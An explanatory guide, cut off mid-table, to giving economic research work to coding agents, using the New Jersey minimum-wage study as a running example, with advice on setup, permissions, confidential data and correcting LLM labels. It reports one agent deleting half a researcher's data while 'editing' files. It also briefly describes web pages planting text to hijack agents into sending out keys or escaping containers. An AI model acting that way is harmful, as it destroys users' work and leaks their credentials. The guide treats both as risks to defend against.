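# Using AI agents for the implementation work of economic research

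## The stages of an empirical paper and what a coding agent does

Empirical economics uses data to study how people, firms and governments behave. Much of it asks whether one thing caused another, such as whether a tax changed spending or a school reform changed earnings. Each such paper takes a lot of implementation work, which means collecting and cleaning data, writing code, running estimates and making tables to carry out research decisions someone has already made. Economists used to do this work themselves or hire students for it, but many now give it to coding agents. A coding agent is a language model (a program trained on large amounts of text to produce text, including computer code, on request) that can also read files, run the code it writes, look at the result and revise, over many steps and with little or no human input. According to Anthropic's *Can coding agents accelerate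 social science?* (2026), regular use among quantitative social scientists in its survey doubled from 20% to 40% between March and October 2026.

### A minimum-wage study from question to paper

On April 1, 1992, New Jersey raised its minimum wage from $4.25 to $5.05 an hour. In the standard model of a competitive labour market, employers respond to such a rise by cutting jobs. David Card and Alan Krueger, two Princeton economists, wanted to know whether New Jersey's employers did. They studied fast-food restaurants in *Minimum Wages and Employment* (1994) because the chains employ many low-wage workers, comply with the law, and have no tips, which would make wages harder to measure.

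After choosing a question, a researcher needs an argument that the estimate measures a causal effect and not some other source of correlation. This argument is the study's identification. If New Jersey's restaurants had fewer workers in November than in February, the law might be the reason, but so might the recession the state was in. Card and Krueger therefore compared New Jersey with neighboring eastern Pennsylvania, where the minimum wage stayed at $4.25. They assumed that without the law, employment would have changed by the same amount in both places, so Pennsylvania's change shows what would have happened in New Jersey. Economists call this assumption parallel trends. Nobody can prove it, because nobody can observe New Jersey without its wage increase, so Card and Krueger could only test its implications. New Jersey restaurants that already paid $5.00 or more had little reason to react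 to the law, and employment at those restaurants fell by 2.16 workers on average, close to the fall of 2.28 in Pennsylvania.

The team collected the data through a telephone survey in two waves. In February and March 1992 the interviewer called each restaurant up to nine times and got answers from 410 of 473. In November and December the team reached 371 of the 410 by phone, then hired someone to drive to the other 39. Six had closed for good, two had closed temporarily, two were under renovation, and 28 of the remaining 29 agreed to an interview.

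In the cleaning stage, Card and Krueger turned the answers into variables. They counted a part-time worker as half a full-time one, set employment at the six closed restaurants to zero, and treated it as missing at the four that were temporarily shut. They found that the interviewer had accidentally called 11 restaurants twice in the first wave because their numbers appeared in more than one phone book. They compared the two sets of answers to estimate how noisy the survey was.

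The estimate itself needs only four numbers, the average full-time-equivalent employment per restaurant in each state and each wave:

| | Before the rise | After the rise | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| New Jersey | 20.44 | 21.03 | +0.59 |
| Pennsylvania | 23.33 | 21.17 | −2.16 |

Subtracting Pennsylvania's change from New Jersey's gives a difference-in-differences estimate of 0.59 − (−2.16) = 2.75 workers per restaurant. Card and Krueger reported it as 2.76, a rise of 13 percent, with a t statistic (the estimate divided by its standard error, which measures its statistical uncertainty) of 2.03. By convention, a value above about 2 counts as statistically significant. Employment in New Jersey barely changed, and nearly four-fifths of the estimate comes from the fall in Pennsylvania, so the result depends almost entirely on whether Pennsylvania was the right comparison.

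A regression, which fits an equation to the data, gives the same kind of estimate while allowing for other differences between restaurants. Card and Krueger's had the form

ΔEᵢ = a + b·Xᵢ + c·NJᵢ + εᵢ

where ΔEᵢ is the change in employment at restaurant i, Xᵢ stands for characteristics such as its chain, NJᵢ equals 1 in New Jersey and 0 in Pennsylvania, and εᵢ is whatever the equation leaves unexplained. The coefficient c is the effect of interest. One complete set of choices about sample, variables, controls, estimator and standard errors is a specification, and different specifications give different answers. With 357 restaurants and no controls, c was 2.33. Controls for chain and ownership left it at 2.30. Card and Krueger then replaced the New Jersey indicator with the percentage by which each restaurant had to raise its starting wage, which implied an effect of 1.72 workers. When they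 added controls for regions within each state to that version, the coefficient shrank and they could no longer rule out an effect of zero. They put the shrinkage down to measurement error in the wage data.

Robustness checks test whether the result holds under other reasonable choices. Card and Krueger counted part-timers as 0.4 or 0.6 of a full-timer, left out 35 restaurants on the New Jersey shore, and dropped restaurants that had needed more than two calls. The estimates changed little. Card and Krueger also ran a placebo test, treating Pennsylvania restaurants as if they had to raise wages to $5.05. They found no effect, but the standard error was so large (22.00, against a main coefficient of 14.92) that the test could hardly have detected one.

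The authors then write the paper. The published version thanks four research assistants by name. Research assistants (RAs) "clean data, write code, and run the first estimates", as Wallsten (2026) writes in *Is AI Replacing Human Research Assistants?*. In return they get training, a letter of recommendation, modest pay and sometimes a line in the acknowledgments. Authors today usually also deposit a replication package, which contains the data, code and instructions other people need to rerun the calculations.

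The argument over New Jersey continued long after publication. David Neumark and William Wascher collected payroll records from 230 restaurants in the same chains and reported, in *The Effect of New Jersey's Minimum Wage Increase on Fast-Food Employment*, that changes in employment varied three times as much in the telephone data as in the payrolls. Card and Krueger (1998) replied in *A Reanalysis of the Effect of the New Jersey Minimum Wage Increase* that trends differed greatly between firms reporting weekly, biweekly and monthly. They found that, after adjusting for this, the combined payroll sample showed no difference in hours growth between the states. That dispute was about measurement, while the wider minimum-wage debate is mostly about identification. Teaching notes from MIT OpenCourseWare (2024) trace much of the debate to the choice of control group and to whether estimates hold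 up when each group may follow its own trend. The title of Neumark and Rodriguez-Lopez's *Modern Difference-in-Differences, Same Old Answer* (2026) suggests that economists still disagree.

### The cycle of a coding agent

A language model on its own only produces text. It becomes an agent when a surrounding program, called a harness, gives it tools, as Goldsmith-Pinkham (2026) explained to economists at the National Bureau of Economic Research (NBER) in *New tools for research in the age of AI*. Claude Code is the harness for Anthropic's models, and Codex is the harness for OpenAI's. The harness sends the model the researcher's request and a list of available tools. When the model's reply contains a request to use a tool, for example to open a file or run a script, the harness does so and adds the result to the text the model works from next. This repeats until a reply contains no tool request.

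Suppose a researcher gives an agent the raw fast-food survey and its codebook, the document that defines each variable, and asks for the difference-in-differences estimate. The agent opens the codebook and finds that managers, full-timers and part-timers are in separate columns. It writes a script that adds them up, with part-timers at half weight, and runs it. The script stops because the file marks missing answers with a period, which made the software read a column of numbers as text. The agent reads the error message, changes the line that imports the data, and runs the script again. It gets four averages, subtracts them to get the estimate, and saves a table with a short summary.

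A chatbot can write the same script, but the researcher has to copy it into a statistics program, run it, and paste the error message back into the chat. Although this is tedious, the researcher handles each step and so sees every intermediate result, while someone who uses an agent may see only the last table.

The cycle repairs only the problems that show up in the output. If the first script had turned the periods into zeros, it would have run without an error. Restaurants with missing answers would have entered the averages as restaurants with no workers, the same as the six that had really closed.

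### From chatbots to agents

Korinek (2025), in *AI Agents for Economic Research*, dates the widespread use of chatbots to the release of ChatGPT in November 2022. These early systems wrote text in a single pass and were unreliable at multi-step mathematics. Reasoning models, which work through a problem in intermediate steps before answering, followed in September 2024 and were much better at derivations and debugging code. Chatbots that could plan a sequence of actions and use tools appeared in December 2024, and Anthropic released Claude Code in February 2025.

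Korinek advised treating agents as a professor treats a team of research assistants, by planning the work, supervising it, and vetting what comes back. He had good reason to include vetting, having more than once seen a chatbot make up plausible figures when it could not reach the data it needed. In August 2025, he judged that agents were not yet capable of independent investigation.

That verdict is out of date. By August 2026, the Harvard economist Jason Furman had a system that turns a one-line topic into a finished paper without further human input, which he describes in *AI-Generated Economics Papers* (2026). More ordinary uses give researchers a better idea of what to expect. Goldsmith-Pinkham, who teaches at Yale, used an agent to rebuild a 2017 study of how mortgages cluster at the size limit for government-backed loans. The agent applied the analysis to public data for 2018 to 2024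 and added newer estimators and a simulated policy change. The whole exercise took about three hours. Schwartz, Andrews and Shapiro ran a language model on 4,452 published replication packages for *An LLM Workflow That Reproduces, Improves, and Extends Published Economics Research* (2026). The model tried to reproduce each paper's numbers and, where it could, speed up the calculations or extend the analysis.

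Furman also built Econvitals, a public site of economic data and analysis, in his spare time, with a lot of help from Claude and a little from research assistants. Irwin (2026) estimates in *AI economic research is getting really good* that this kind of work used to take thousands of hours and a seven-figure budget. Furman told Irwin that with fact-checking agents the output is more reliable than any human's, but still less creative than the best people's. This is the opinion of one enthusiastic and very experienced user, and it depends heavily on the condition "if done properly".

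### Who decides and who carries out

In the November 2026 lecture *Will AI replace RAs/Professors/Economists?*, Goldsmith-Pinkham split knowledge work into production, verification and judgement. The question for production is whether anyone can make the output at all, for verification whether the output is correct, and for judgement whether it is what the researcher wanted. In the New Jersey study, production means writing and running the regression, and verification means checking that 2.76 follows from the survey answers and the stated rules. Judgement means deciding whether Pennsylvania is a fair comparison and whether workers per restaurant is the right thing to count. If the answer to either is no, the table can be useless even if it contains no errors.

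AI has made it easy to produce work but has helped less with checking it. Goldsmith-Pinkham warned the NBER audience about "verification debt", the backlog of unchecked work that grows as people delegate more. He recommends delegating most where the output is easy to check and working side by side with the agent where it is not. He thinks the mortgage study was easy to rebuild because the agent was following a path that someone else had laid out, and that finding new questions is much harder. His *Research in the Time of AI* (2026) makes a similar distinction. It says that language models can write code, clean data and implement estimators, but that knowing which questions matter and what makes a research design credible remains with people, at least for now.

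Many economists have settled on a division of labour in which people make the decisions and agents carry them out. This is a sensible starting point, but some tasks require both deciding and carrying out.

Removing outliers, observations that lie far from all the others, can change a paper's main finding even though it looks like routine cleaning. In Card and Krueger's regression sample, employment changed by −0.24 workers on average, with a standard deviation (a measure of spread) of 8.8. A common rule drops anything more than three standard deviations from the average, which here means a gain or loss of more than about 26 workers. Suppose, with invented figures, that four of 78 Pennsylvania restaurants had each lost 30 workers and the rule removed only those four. The average change among the remaining 74 would be −0.66 instead of −2.16, and the estimate would drop from 2.75 to 1.25. Because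 the published t statistic was barely large enough to be statistically significant, the main finding would almost certainly change from "employment rose" to "no detectable effect".

The rule has some justification, because the payroll comparison suggests that some of the large swings in the telephone survey were errors. But restaurants do sometimes lose 30 workers, and if these four did, the rule discards part of what the study was meant to measure.

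Zeros raise the same problem. A restaurant with no employees looks like a data-entry mistake, and a data-cleaning script might well delete it. Card and Krueger kept their six closed restaurants because a minimum wage can destroy jobs by closing businesses. Deleting them would probably have changed the estimate very little, since closures were about equally rare in the two states, but the estimate would then have covered only restaurants that survived.

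An agent told to "clean the data" has to decide how to handle extreme values and zeros, and it may record its choice in one line of a script that no one opens. Agents also choose statistical models. The political scientist Tom Pepinsky, describing his first trials of Claude Code in January 2026 in *Agentic AI and Social Science Research Practice*, reports that the agent guesses a model, usually correctly, if the user does not name one. Shin (2026) warns in *An Auditable AI Agent Loop for Empirical Economics* that coding agents widen "hidden researcher degrees of freedom", the choices that shape a result without appearing in the paper. Anyone who delegates the cleaning therefore has to specify beforehand how the agent should treat outliers, zeros and blanks, or check its choices in the script afterwards.

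## Setting up an agent on a research project

A coding agent works in a folder on the researcher's computer. Setting up the agent mostly means arranging that folder, writing a few text files for the agent to read, and limiting what it can open, change or send. Rules for handling outliers, zeros and blanks belong in those files, so the agent has the same rules in every session.

Researchers have published several such set-ups. Goldsmith-Pinkham's *Getting Started with Claude Code* opens a series of posts for empirical economists. Sant'Anna's *My Claude Code Setup* (2026) documents a template that other academics can copy. Innovations for Poverty Action (IPA), a nonprofit that runs field studies on poverty, gives its staff instructions in *Claude Code for Research and Project Management*. All three use Claude Code, but Codex has equivalents of most of the features below.

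### Folders, raw data and version control

Without precautions, an agent can delete data while carrying out an ordinary request. Brookings' *The train has left the station*, an article by social scientists who use agents, reports that one of them, Messing, asked an agent to clean up some code and data files. While "editing" a file, the agent deleted half of the data, which were eventually recoverable.

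Researchers usually protect raw data by keeping it in a folder that the agent can read but not change. Scripts load the raw files, save cleaned data in a second folder, and put tables and figures in a third. If a script mistakenly deletes half the observations, the researcher can correct it and run it again on the original data. In *Permissions, Sandboxes, and Autonomous Agents*, Goldsmith-Pinkham describes a research agent that has read-only access to a project's main database and uses one folder for its outputs and another for scratch work.

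Version control covers the files that the agent does have to change. The standard program, git, saves a snapshot of the project (a commit) whenever someone asks for one, and shows line by line what changed between snapshots. This makes mistakes reversible and easier to see. One episode of Markus' Academy's *Paul Goldsmith-Pinkham Mini-Series on Claude Code for Applied Economists* follows a replication as a chain of commits, which the researcher reviews one change at a time. A line that drops outliers is much easier to spot in a ten-line change than in a finished script of 500 lines.

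Git can restore only what someone has committed, and researchers often leave large or confidential data files out of it, so the data need a separate backup. An agent can also run git commands that erase uncommitted work. Sant'Anna guards against this with hooks, small programs that the harness runs at set moments, such as just before the agent executes a command. One hook blocks the most destructive git commands and also blocks merging two versions of a project while either the code or the text has uncommitted changes.

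### Standing instructions and reusable procedures

Each Claude Code session starts without the previous conversation. A standing instruction file, which Claude Code calls CLAUDE.md, saves the researcher from explaining the project again, because the harness loads it every time. Anthropic's *How Claude remembers your project* recommends adding a rule when the agent makes the same mistake a second time, or when the user types a correction that they also typed last session. For the New Jersey survey, the file might include these lines:

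- Raw data are in `data/raw`. Never write there.
- A period means a missing answer, not zero.
- Count a part-time worker as half a full-time worker.
- Permanently closed restaurants have zero employment. Temporarily closed ones are missing.
- Do not drop outliers. List them and ask.

In its example instruction for Stata, a statistics program, IPA tells the agent where to find Stata and asks it to read the log after every run and treat any line with a return code such as r(111) as an error. Without such a rule, an agent could mistake a script that stopped halfway for one that finished.

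Shorter files work better. Sant'Anna aims for about 120 lines, based on an estimate that Claude reliably follows 100 to 150 custom instructions. He warns that if a file is overloaded, Claude can stop following some of the rules without any sign. Newer models may need even fewer instructions. Anthropic removed over 80% of Claude Code's built-in instructions for its more advanced models, according to *The new rules of context engineering for Claude 5 generation models*.

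An instruction file cannot enforce its rules, because the model receives it as text along with everything else and may still act against it. To prevent actions that must never happen, Anthropic recommends a hook, which works whatever the model decides. A rule such as "Never write to `data/raw`" should therefore be in the instruction file and also be enforced by the folder's permissions.

Procedures that only some sessions need can go in separate files, which Claude Code calls skills. *Making It Yours*, a guide for research assistants, includes a `/check-merge` skill for joining two datasets. It looks for problems such as duplicate identifiers that could cause a many-to-many merge. If a restaurant appears twice in the first wave of a survey and twice in the second, such a merge produces four rows for it. With a skill, the agent runs the same check each time, and the researcher does not have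 to remember how to ask for it. Sant'Anna's template has 61 skills, but its advice to newcomers is to start with the instruction file and two or three skills.

### Reviewing a plan before any code runs

Claude Code has a plan mode, in which the agent reads the project and proposes an approach but normally cannot edit files until the user approves. IPA tells its staff to start in this mode. Reviewing the plan lets the researcher catch research decisions that the agent would otherwise make alone. For example, if the plan for the New Jersey data includes "remove employment changes beyond three standard deviations", the researcher can delete that step before it affects an estimate. A step as vague as "clean the data" leaves nothing to review, so a useful plan states the sample, the treatment of missing and extreme values, the number of rows expected after each merge, and the specification.

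An economics team at Amazon tests whether its agents plan well. *AI Coding Agents in an Economics Team* (Guglielmone Nemi, 2026) gives the example of a deliberately vague request to run all clients under €300,000, in all markets, at 20% above "last cycle". To pass, the agent's plan has to clarify which dates "last cycle" covers, identify the source table, try one case before the full run, and estimate the total effort.

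Sant'Anna warns that an agent can still edit unrelated files or run destructive commands after the user approves its plan, because it works with all the permissions in its settings. It helps to save the plan in the project folder and compare it with the agent's changes afterwards.

### The context window and what a summary loses

A model can work with only a limited amount of text at once, called its context window. Developers measure the window in tokens, each roughly three-quarters of a word. It has to hold the researcher's requests, the instruction file, every file the agent has opened, and all the output its scripts have printed. The harness sends all of this to the model again at each step. Some models in Claude Code now have windows of a million tokens, or about 750,000 words, which is five times the limit in Goldsmith-Pinkham's guide.

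A larger context window is not necessarily worth filling. Goldsmith-Pinkham found the thirtieth exchange of a session noticeably worse than the third, although newer models seemed to degrade more slowly. Brookings reports that quality can fall long before the window is full. Spletzer (2026), in *Autocompact at 400k Feels About Right*, still tries to stay under 200,000 tokens. Although these are users' impressions rather than measurements, they are consistent.

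When a session gets too long, Claude Code replaces the conversation with a summary, a step called compaction. Since December 2026, users have been able to set compaction to happen at 400,000 tokens. The instruction file normally reloads afterwards because it is on disk. *What survives /compact in Claude Code*, by rulestack, reports a small test of eight compactions. The instruction file came back every time, but the text of a skill used earlier in the session was missing twice.

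Decisions that exist only in the conversation are more likely to be lost. Suppose a researcher tells the agent early on to treat employment at the four temporarily closed restaurants as missing, not zero. Two hours later, all that remains of this in the conversation summary is "cleaned the employment variable". If the agent then rewrites the cleaning script, it may fill those four blanks with zeros, and the code will run without an error.

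For this reason, researchers keep plans, decisions and progress notes in files. Goldsmith-Pinkham suggests having the agent write what it has done and what remains in `progress.md`, then starting a new session that reads the file. Users can also trigger the summary themselves and specify what it must keep. In Sant'Anna's template, a hook records the changed files and the current plan in a session log, so a log always exists, but the agent or the researcher has to add the reasons for decisions. The cleaning log, which records every change to the data, needs the same care.

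### Permissions and access keys

Goldsmith-Pinkham distinguishes two kinds of permission. Folder access determines which files the agent can read or change, and tool access determines what it can do, such as run scripts, install software or use the internet. Claude Code also lets the user choose how often it asks for permission. In manual mode it asks before each action. In auto mode it carries out routine steps and holds back those that an automatic check flags as risky. A third setting skips the prompts altogether. According to Sant'Anna, recent versions start in auto mode.

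Permission prompts protect less than they seem to, because people soon start approving them without reading them. Goldsmith-Pinkham prefers to limit what the agent can access beforehand and then let it work freely. One way is to run it in a container, a closed-off environment on the computer that holds only the folders the researcher puts there. The agent can still ruin those folders by mistake, but nothing outside the container.

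Access keys, the digital passwords that let a program into a server, a database or a paid service, should be stored where the agent can't reach them. An agent started in the user's home folder without restrictions can reach all the keys stored there and every other project. If it opens a key file, the key is included in the text sent to the model's provider. The agent could also use the key to change a remote database that the researcher never meant it to access.

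Web access adds another danger because a page may contain text that someone planted to take control of an agent. Anthropic's *Beyond permission prompts* explains why an agent needs limits on both file access and network access. A hijacked agent could send out keys if its network access were unrestricted, and it could break out of its container if its file access were unrestricted. This matters in economics because collecting data from websites is one of the tasks researchers most like to delegate.

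### Working with confidential data

Running an agent in a container does not keep data private. The agent's scripts run on the researcher's own machine, but the model usually runs on the provider's servers. *AI-assisted coding*, a researcher's guide to working under data-use agreements, points out that any file the agent reads is sent to those servers. So is anything a script prints, including a few example rows.

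Giving an agent access to participant data can break a promise the researchers have made, as well as a rule. IPA's *Data Security Protocol* limits access to identifying information to people named in the study's ethics submission. Deleting names may not be enough to de-identify the data, since IPA's examples of identifying information include birth dates and any geographic area smaller than a state or province. IPA therefore allows Claude to be used only with data that IPA classifies as public or internal.

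The terms that cover the data also depend on the type of account. Personal Claude subscriptions come under consumer terms, and a setting determines whether Anthropic may train models on the conversations. Team, Enterprise and Education plans come under commercial terms, as does direct pay-per-use access. Even with these better terms, researchers still need the data owner's permission. For truly sensitive data, Goldsmith-Pinkham recommends a model that runs on the researcher's own computer.

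An agent can still help write code for data it never sees. Researchers give it the codebook, the analysis plan and an earlier script, and ask for code that fits those variables. The agent can test its code on synthetic data, which are records it invents with the same column names, value codes and missing-value marks as the real data. The researcher then runs the script on the real data, on a machine the agent cannot reach, and returns only the error messages. IPA also lets staff share logs, but someone should read them first, because a log can contain individual records if the script printed any.

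Synthetic data contain only the problems someone thought to include. A synthetic version of the New Jersey survey, built from the codebook, would not have had the duplicate entries for the 11 restaurants that the interviewer called twice. The script would pass every test and then count those restaurants twice in the real data, so a person with access to those data still has to inspect the results.

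### How the three set-ups differ

| | Goldsmith-Pinkham | Sant'Anna | IPA |
|---|---|---|---|
| Instructions and notes | Progress files and skills | Short instruction file, 37 rules, 61 skills, saved plans and logs | Instruction file, memory and skills for recurring tasks |
| Permissions | Auto mode, or no prompts inside a container | Nearly everything allowed, with hooks against some commands | Plan mode first, then a choice of modes |
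| Confidential data | Nothing the user would not put on Dropbox | User adds blocks and checks the terms | No participant data, ever |

Sant'Anna developed the template while preparing a doctoral course with six lectures of more than 140 slides each. Most errors in preparing lectures are visible and reversible, which makes it easier to defend giving the agent broad permissions. The template has no rules that stop the agent from reading particular files, so anyone who copies it for a project with restricted data has to add them.

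IPA works with people whose information could harm them if it leaked, and no backup can reverse a leak. Goldsmith-Pinkham's Dropbox test is easier to remember than IPA's classification but a weaker guide, because a data-use agreement may allow storage on Dropbox and still forbid sending the records to an AI company. IPA's rule is the safer default for data about people, and a container is a good addition for work with public data. All three set-ups rest mainly on their authors' experience, since none comes with a comparison of projects with and without it.

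### What a subscription costs

Claude's free plan does not include Claude Code. Anthropic's *Plans & pricing* lists these individual plans:

| Plan | Monthly price | Weekly usage |
|---|---|---|
| Pro | $20, or $200 for a year up front | Standard |
| Max | $100 | 5 times Pro |
| Ultra | $200 | 10 times Pro |

Anthropic's Pro subscribers pay extra for Fable, its top model tier for general users, while Max includes Fable for up to half of the weekly allowance. Older guides call the two larger plans by their former names, Max 5x and Max 20x. EconoTimes' *Claude Drops Five-Hour Cap for Verified Ultra Subscribers* (2026) reported the name change in October. OpenAI's Pro plans, which include Codex, cost $100, $200 or $500 a month, according to *About ChatGPT Pro tiers*.

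Goldsmith-Pinkham advises beginners to take the $20 or the $100 Claude plan. *Anthropic Subscriptions Offer 5x+ More Value Than OpenAI* (Megalaa, Kan and Patel, 2026) describes subscriptions as highly subsidized, so these prices may rise, and a multi-year grant budget should allow for that.

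## Collecting data and coding documents into variables

Card and Krueger collected their data by telephone, but much of what economists study is already in writing, in laws, company filings, newspapers and job advertisements. Before a regression can use these documents, someone has to find and read each one and record its contents as a value, such as "remote job: yes". The size of a dataset used to depend on how many hours of reading a project could pay for. Language models have made the reading cheap, but they make mistakes that can badly distort an estimate even when nearly all the values are correct.

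### Who finds the documents

*Deep Research on a Loop* (Afonso, Galiani and colleagues, 2026) distinguishes three tiers of AI involvement in building a dataset. At the first tier, the researcher supplies the documents and the model labels them, for example by marking each of 10,000 headlines as good or bad news for a company. At the second, the researcher designs a pipeline, a fixed series of steps such as download, extract and classify, and the model carries out some of them. At the third, the researcher gives an agent a question, and the agent finds the sources itself, deciding where to search, which source to trust and how to code the answer.

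Each tier adds a kind of error. A model that labels supplied documents can mislabel them, which a person can check by reading the same documents. A pipeline can also lose documents between steps. An agent that finds its own sources can also miss the best one, and someone who checks only the sources it cited will not notice.

### Deep Research on a Loop

Suppose a researcher wants to know how much local governments could borrow in 30 countries over 20 years. Asking a chatbot 600 separate questions would produce 600 memos, each with its own sources and its own idea of what counts as permission to borrow. Afonso and colleagues' method avoids this by fixing the questions first and then putting the same ones to every country and year:

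1. The researcher describes the goal in ordinary language, and a design agent turns it into a codebook. For each variable, the codebook has a precise question, the allowed answers and the rules for choosing between them.
2. The design agent also lists the units, meaning the rows of the future dataset. Here these are the 600 combinations of country and year.
3. An evidence policy ranks the types of source, for example constitutions above statutes and statutes above academic summaries, and sets out what to do when two sources disagree. It requires a word-for-word quotation for every answer, with a link or page number and the exact place in the document.
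4. The researcher freezes all of this in a protocol, which also records the model version, so that the rules cannot drift during the work.
5. A second agent runs once for each unit. It searches, reads and codes, but it may not add variables or reinterpret the rules.
6. Where the agent finds no answer, it records a gap, with a note of what it searched for and why it failed. An empty cell could mean that nobody looked, and the gap record rules that out.

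If a rule doesn't work, the researcher can write a new version of the protocol and run the agent again. The old values stay in the file next to the new ones.

Afonso and colleagues tested the method on the Global Tax Expenditures Database, which records the revenue that governments give up through tax exemptions, deductions and credits. The agent had to produce a 2025 update for eight countries in Latin America and the Caribbean. The existing codebook had 18 loosely worded prompts for human coders. The design agent turned them into 22 questions with fixed answer categories and added five questions for Barbados and Jamaica, for a total of 181 cells to fill. Another 48 cells were for six amounts per country: the total revenue given up and the parts due to value-added tax, personal income tax, corporate income tax, customs duties and tax holidays.

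The agent drew on 129 sources and filled all 181 qualitative cells, but only 16 of the 48 quantitative ones. The computing would have cost about $21 at list prices, although the team used a flat-rate subscription.

Most of the gaps resulted from a rule in the protocol that all of a country's amounts had to come from the same report and year, with documented exceptions. The rule was meant to let readers compare one tax with another. Many reports in the region give separate figures for value-added tax and income tax but lump the smaller items together. The agent could have filled more cells with figures from other reports or years, but this would have broken the rule, so it recorded gaps. A researcher who cares more about coverage than comparability could relax the rule and run the agent again.

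Nobody knows yet how accurate the filled cells are. The method includes a verification stage in which a separate agent rereads each cited source and judges whether it supports the recorded value. Afonso and colleagues queued this stage but did not run it, and they did not compare the results with the published database. The agent gave an answer in 181 of 181 cases, but it could have been right in far fewer. It might have answered every time because the questions were easy, or because it sometimes picked a category when it should have recorded a gap.

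For example, Argentina's report left out the peso total for value-added tax, so the agent added two rows of the same table, 10,632,064.4 and 1,311,227.6 million pesos, and recorded 11,943,292.0 million. The sum is correct, and the agent noted what it had done. A verifier who knows Argentine taxes would have to judge whether those two rows make up the whole total, but could do so in minutes using the quotation and table reference in the record.

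Rereading the cited sources would catch invented quotations and many misreadings, but it would miss cases where an agent quotes a borrowing law accurately and overlooks a later amendment. Afonso and colleagues also point out that the mistakes of different human coders partly cancel out, while a model's bias affects every country in the same way. In a 2025 benchmark they cite, Liu and Quan found that the best agent retrieved the right economic figure from official websites in 46.9% of tasks, compared with 93.3% for human experts. Agents have improved a great deal since then, but this result is still a good reason to verify their work.

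### From company filings to a database

A pipeline leaves fewer decisions to the agent. In *From EDGAR Filings to a Structured Database using Claude Code*, Goldsmith-Pinkham examined whether American companies wrote more about tariffs after the 2025 increases. Listed companies must describe their material risks in Item 1A of their annual reports, which are available in EDGAR, the securities regulator's public database. He therefore knew where the data were and could tell the agent which 30 or so firms to cover.

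Before writing any code, the agent asked how it should detect tariff language. It could search for keywords or, at a higher cost, have a language model classify the text. Goldsmith-Pinkham chose keywords. The agent then wrote about 480 lines of code to download the reports, cut out Item 1A and store the text in a database. The code reads the filings without using a language model, so running it again on the same files gives the same result.

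The first run found Item 1A in 112 of 120 reports. Honeywell and Intel had put "Item 1A" and "Risk Factors" on separate lines, while the script searched for them on one line. A small fix raised the count to 119, leaving only a 3M report to handle by hand. Goldsmith-Pinkham noticed the problem because the script produced a quality report listing failed and suspiciously short extractions. If the script had instead stored an empty text for each failure, Honeywell and Intel would have appeared to have no concerns about tariffs.

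The exercise took about 30 minutes. It found 25 paragraphs about tariffs in the 2010 reports and between 26 and 35 a year from 2022 to 2025. The choice of keywords affects this comparison. During the session, Goldsmith-Pinkham added "liberation day", a name for the tariff announcement of April 2, 2025. Reports from 2010 could not have used the phrase in that sense, so adding it can raise the later counts but not the 2010 count.

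### How well models read

Recent tests in economics are mostly encouraging. *A Practitioner's Guide to Using Large Language Models and Generative AI* (Ferrara 2026) reviews several from economic history. Bäcker-Peral and colleagues used a model to read old tables of county vehicle registrations, which cut critical parsing errors from around 40% to under 1%. Their regression results were statistically indistinguishable from those based on human transcription. Dahl and colleagues trained a small, specialized model that runs on a laptop to assign standard codes to historical job descriptions. It learned from 15.8 million examples that historians had already coded, and its accuracy was 96%. Asirvatham and colleagues compared GPT's scores with human labels on more than a thousand tasks and found that the two usually agreed. Afonso and colleagues cite a 2025 study of difficult Spanish texts in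 which leading models were more accurate than outsourced human coders, and far more consistent.

Results like these do not automatically carry over to the next project. Ferrara also cites Yin and colleagues, who had several models score the same occupations and found differences large enough to change the sign of a later estimate. Given a barely legible scan, a model may produce clean, plausible text that is not on the page. It may also guess a label from the wrong clues. Asirvatham and colleagues test for this by deleting the words that carry the attribute and running the model again. If a politician's environmentalism score hardly changes after every sentence about the environment is deleted, the model was probably inferring it from something else, such as the politician's party.

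The prompt strongly affects the quality of the coding because it replaces the codebook. Ferrara's rule of thumb is that a prompt is finished only when a new research assistant could follow it without further explanation. It should define every category, include an "uncertain" option, and use the vocabulary of the documents. For example, American newspapers rarely used the word "lynching" for mob killings before the 1880s, so a prompt that relies on the word will miss early cases.

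Large collections can still be expensive to process. Ferrara estimates that sending 20 million newspaper pages to GPT-5.5 would cost at least $600,000. For a study of how newspapers wrote about Chinese immigrants around 1882, he first narrowed 524,458 pages to the 11,011 that mentioned Chinese people, and sent only those to a model. A first filter like this needs high recall (the share of relevant documents it keeps) because later steps cannot recover a page it drops. High precision (the share of kept documents that are relevant) matters less at this stage because the better model at the next step can remove irrelevant pages.

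### Correcting a share

Even a good model mislabels some documents, but a researcher can measure the error and remove it from the result. This requires a validation sample, a random subset of documents that people also label.

Suppose a researcher has 100,000 news articles and wants to know what share of them are pessimistic about the economy. The model labels 30% of them pessimistic. People then read a random 500 and label 24% of those pessimistic, while the model's figure for the same 500 is 29%. So the model overcounts by 5 percentage points, and the researcher takes that off the overall figure:

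corrected share = average model label over all documents + average of (human label − model label) in the validation sample

corrected share = 0.30 + (0.24 − 0.29) = 0.25

The estimate is 25% rather than the 24% that people found because the share of articles the model labeled pessimistic was one point lower in the sample than in the whole collection. This suggests that the random sample included slightly too few pessimistic articles, and the formula adjusts for that.

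The model's labels also reduce the margin of error. Suppose that only the model labeled the article "pessimistic" in 7% of the sample, and only the people did in 2%. The standard error would be 1.9 percentage points for the human labels alone and 1.3 for the corrected share. To get the same precision without the model, people would have to read about 1,030 articles instead of 500. If the model were worse, and disagreed with people on more than about 18% of articles in this example, the researcher would do better to ignore its labels and report 24%.

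A researcher who skipped the validation sample would report 30%, with a standard error of only 0.14 points. Labelling another million articles would reduce the standard error but not the 5-point mistake.

### When the label is an explanatory variable

Researchers often use labels as a yes/no explanatory variable in a regression, for example to test whether remote jobs pay more. When some jobs are labelled wrongly, each group includes jobs that belong in the other, so the gap in average pay between the labelled groups is usually smaller than the true gap.

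If the labelling mistakes are random, the size of this effect is easy to work out. "Random" here means that mislabelled jobs pay the same on average as other jobs of their true type. Let on-site jobs pay μ on average and remote jobs μ + β. The average pay in any group is then μ plus β times the share of the group that is truly remote. Subtracting the average of the jobs labelled 0 from the average of those labelled 1 removes μ and leaves

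estimated coefficient = β × [P(true = 1 | label = 1) − P(true = 1 | label = 0)]

The first probability is the share of jobs labelled remote that are actually remote, and the second is the share of jobs labelled on site that are actually remote. With perfect labels, the bracket equals 1 − 0 = 1, and the estimate is correct. Any random mislabelling makes the bracket smaller than 1.

Farahat (2026), in *Who Is the Regression About?*, had a small language model label 35,618 LinkedIn job postings as remote or not, and split them into ten groups by how common remote work was. These are the counts for the group where it was rarest, with the employer's own entry as the truth:

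| | Really remote | Not remote | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Labelled remote | 16 | 10 | 26 |
| Labelled not remote | 44 | 3,492 | 3,536 |

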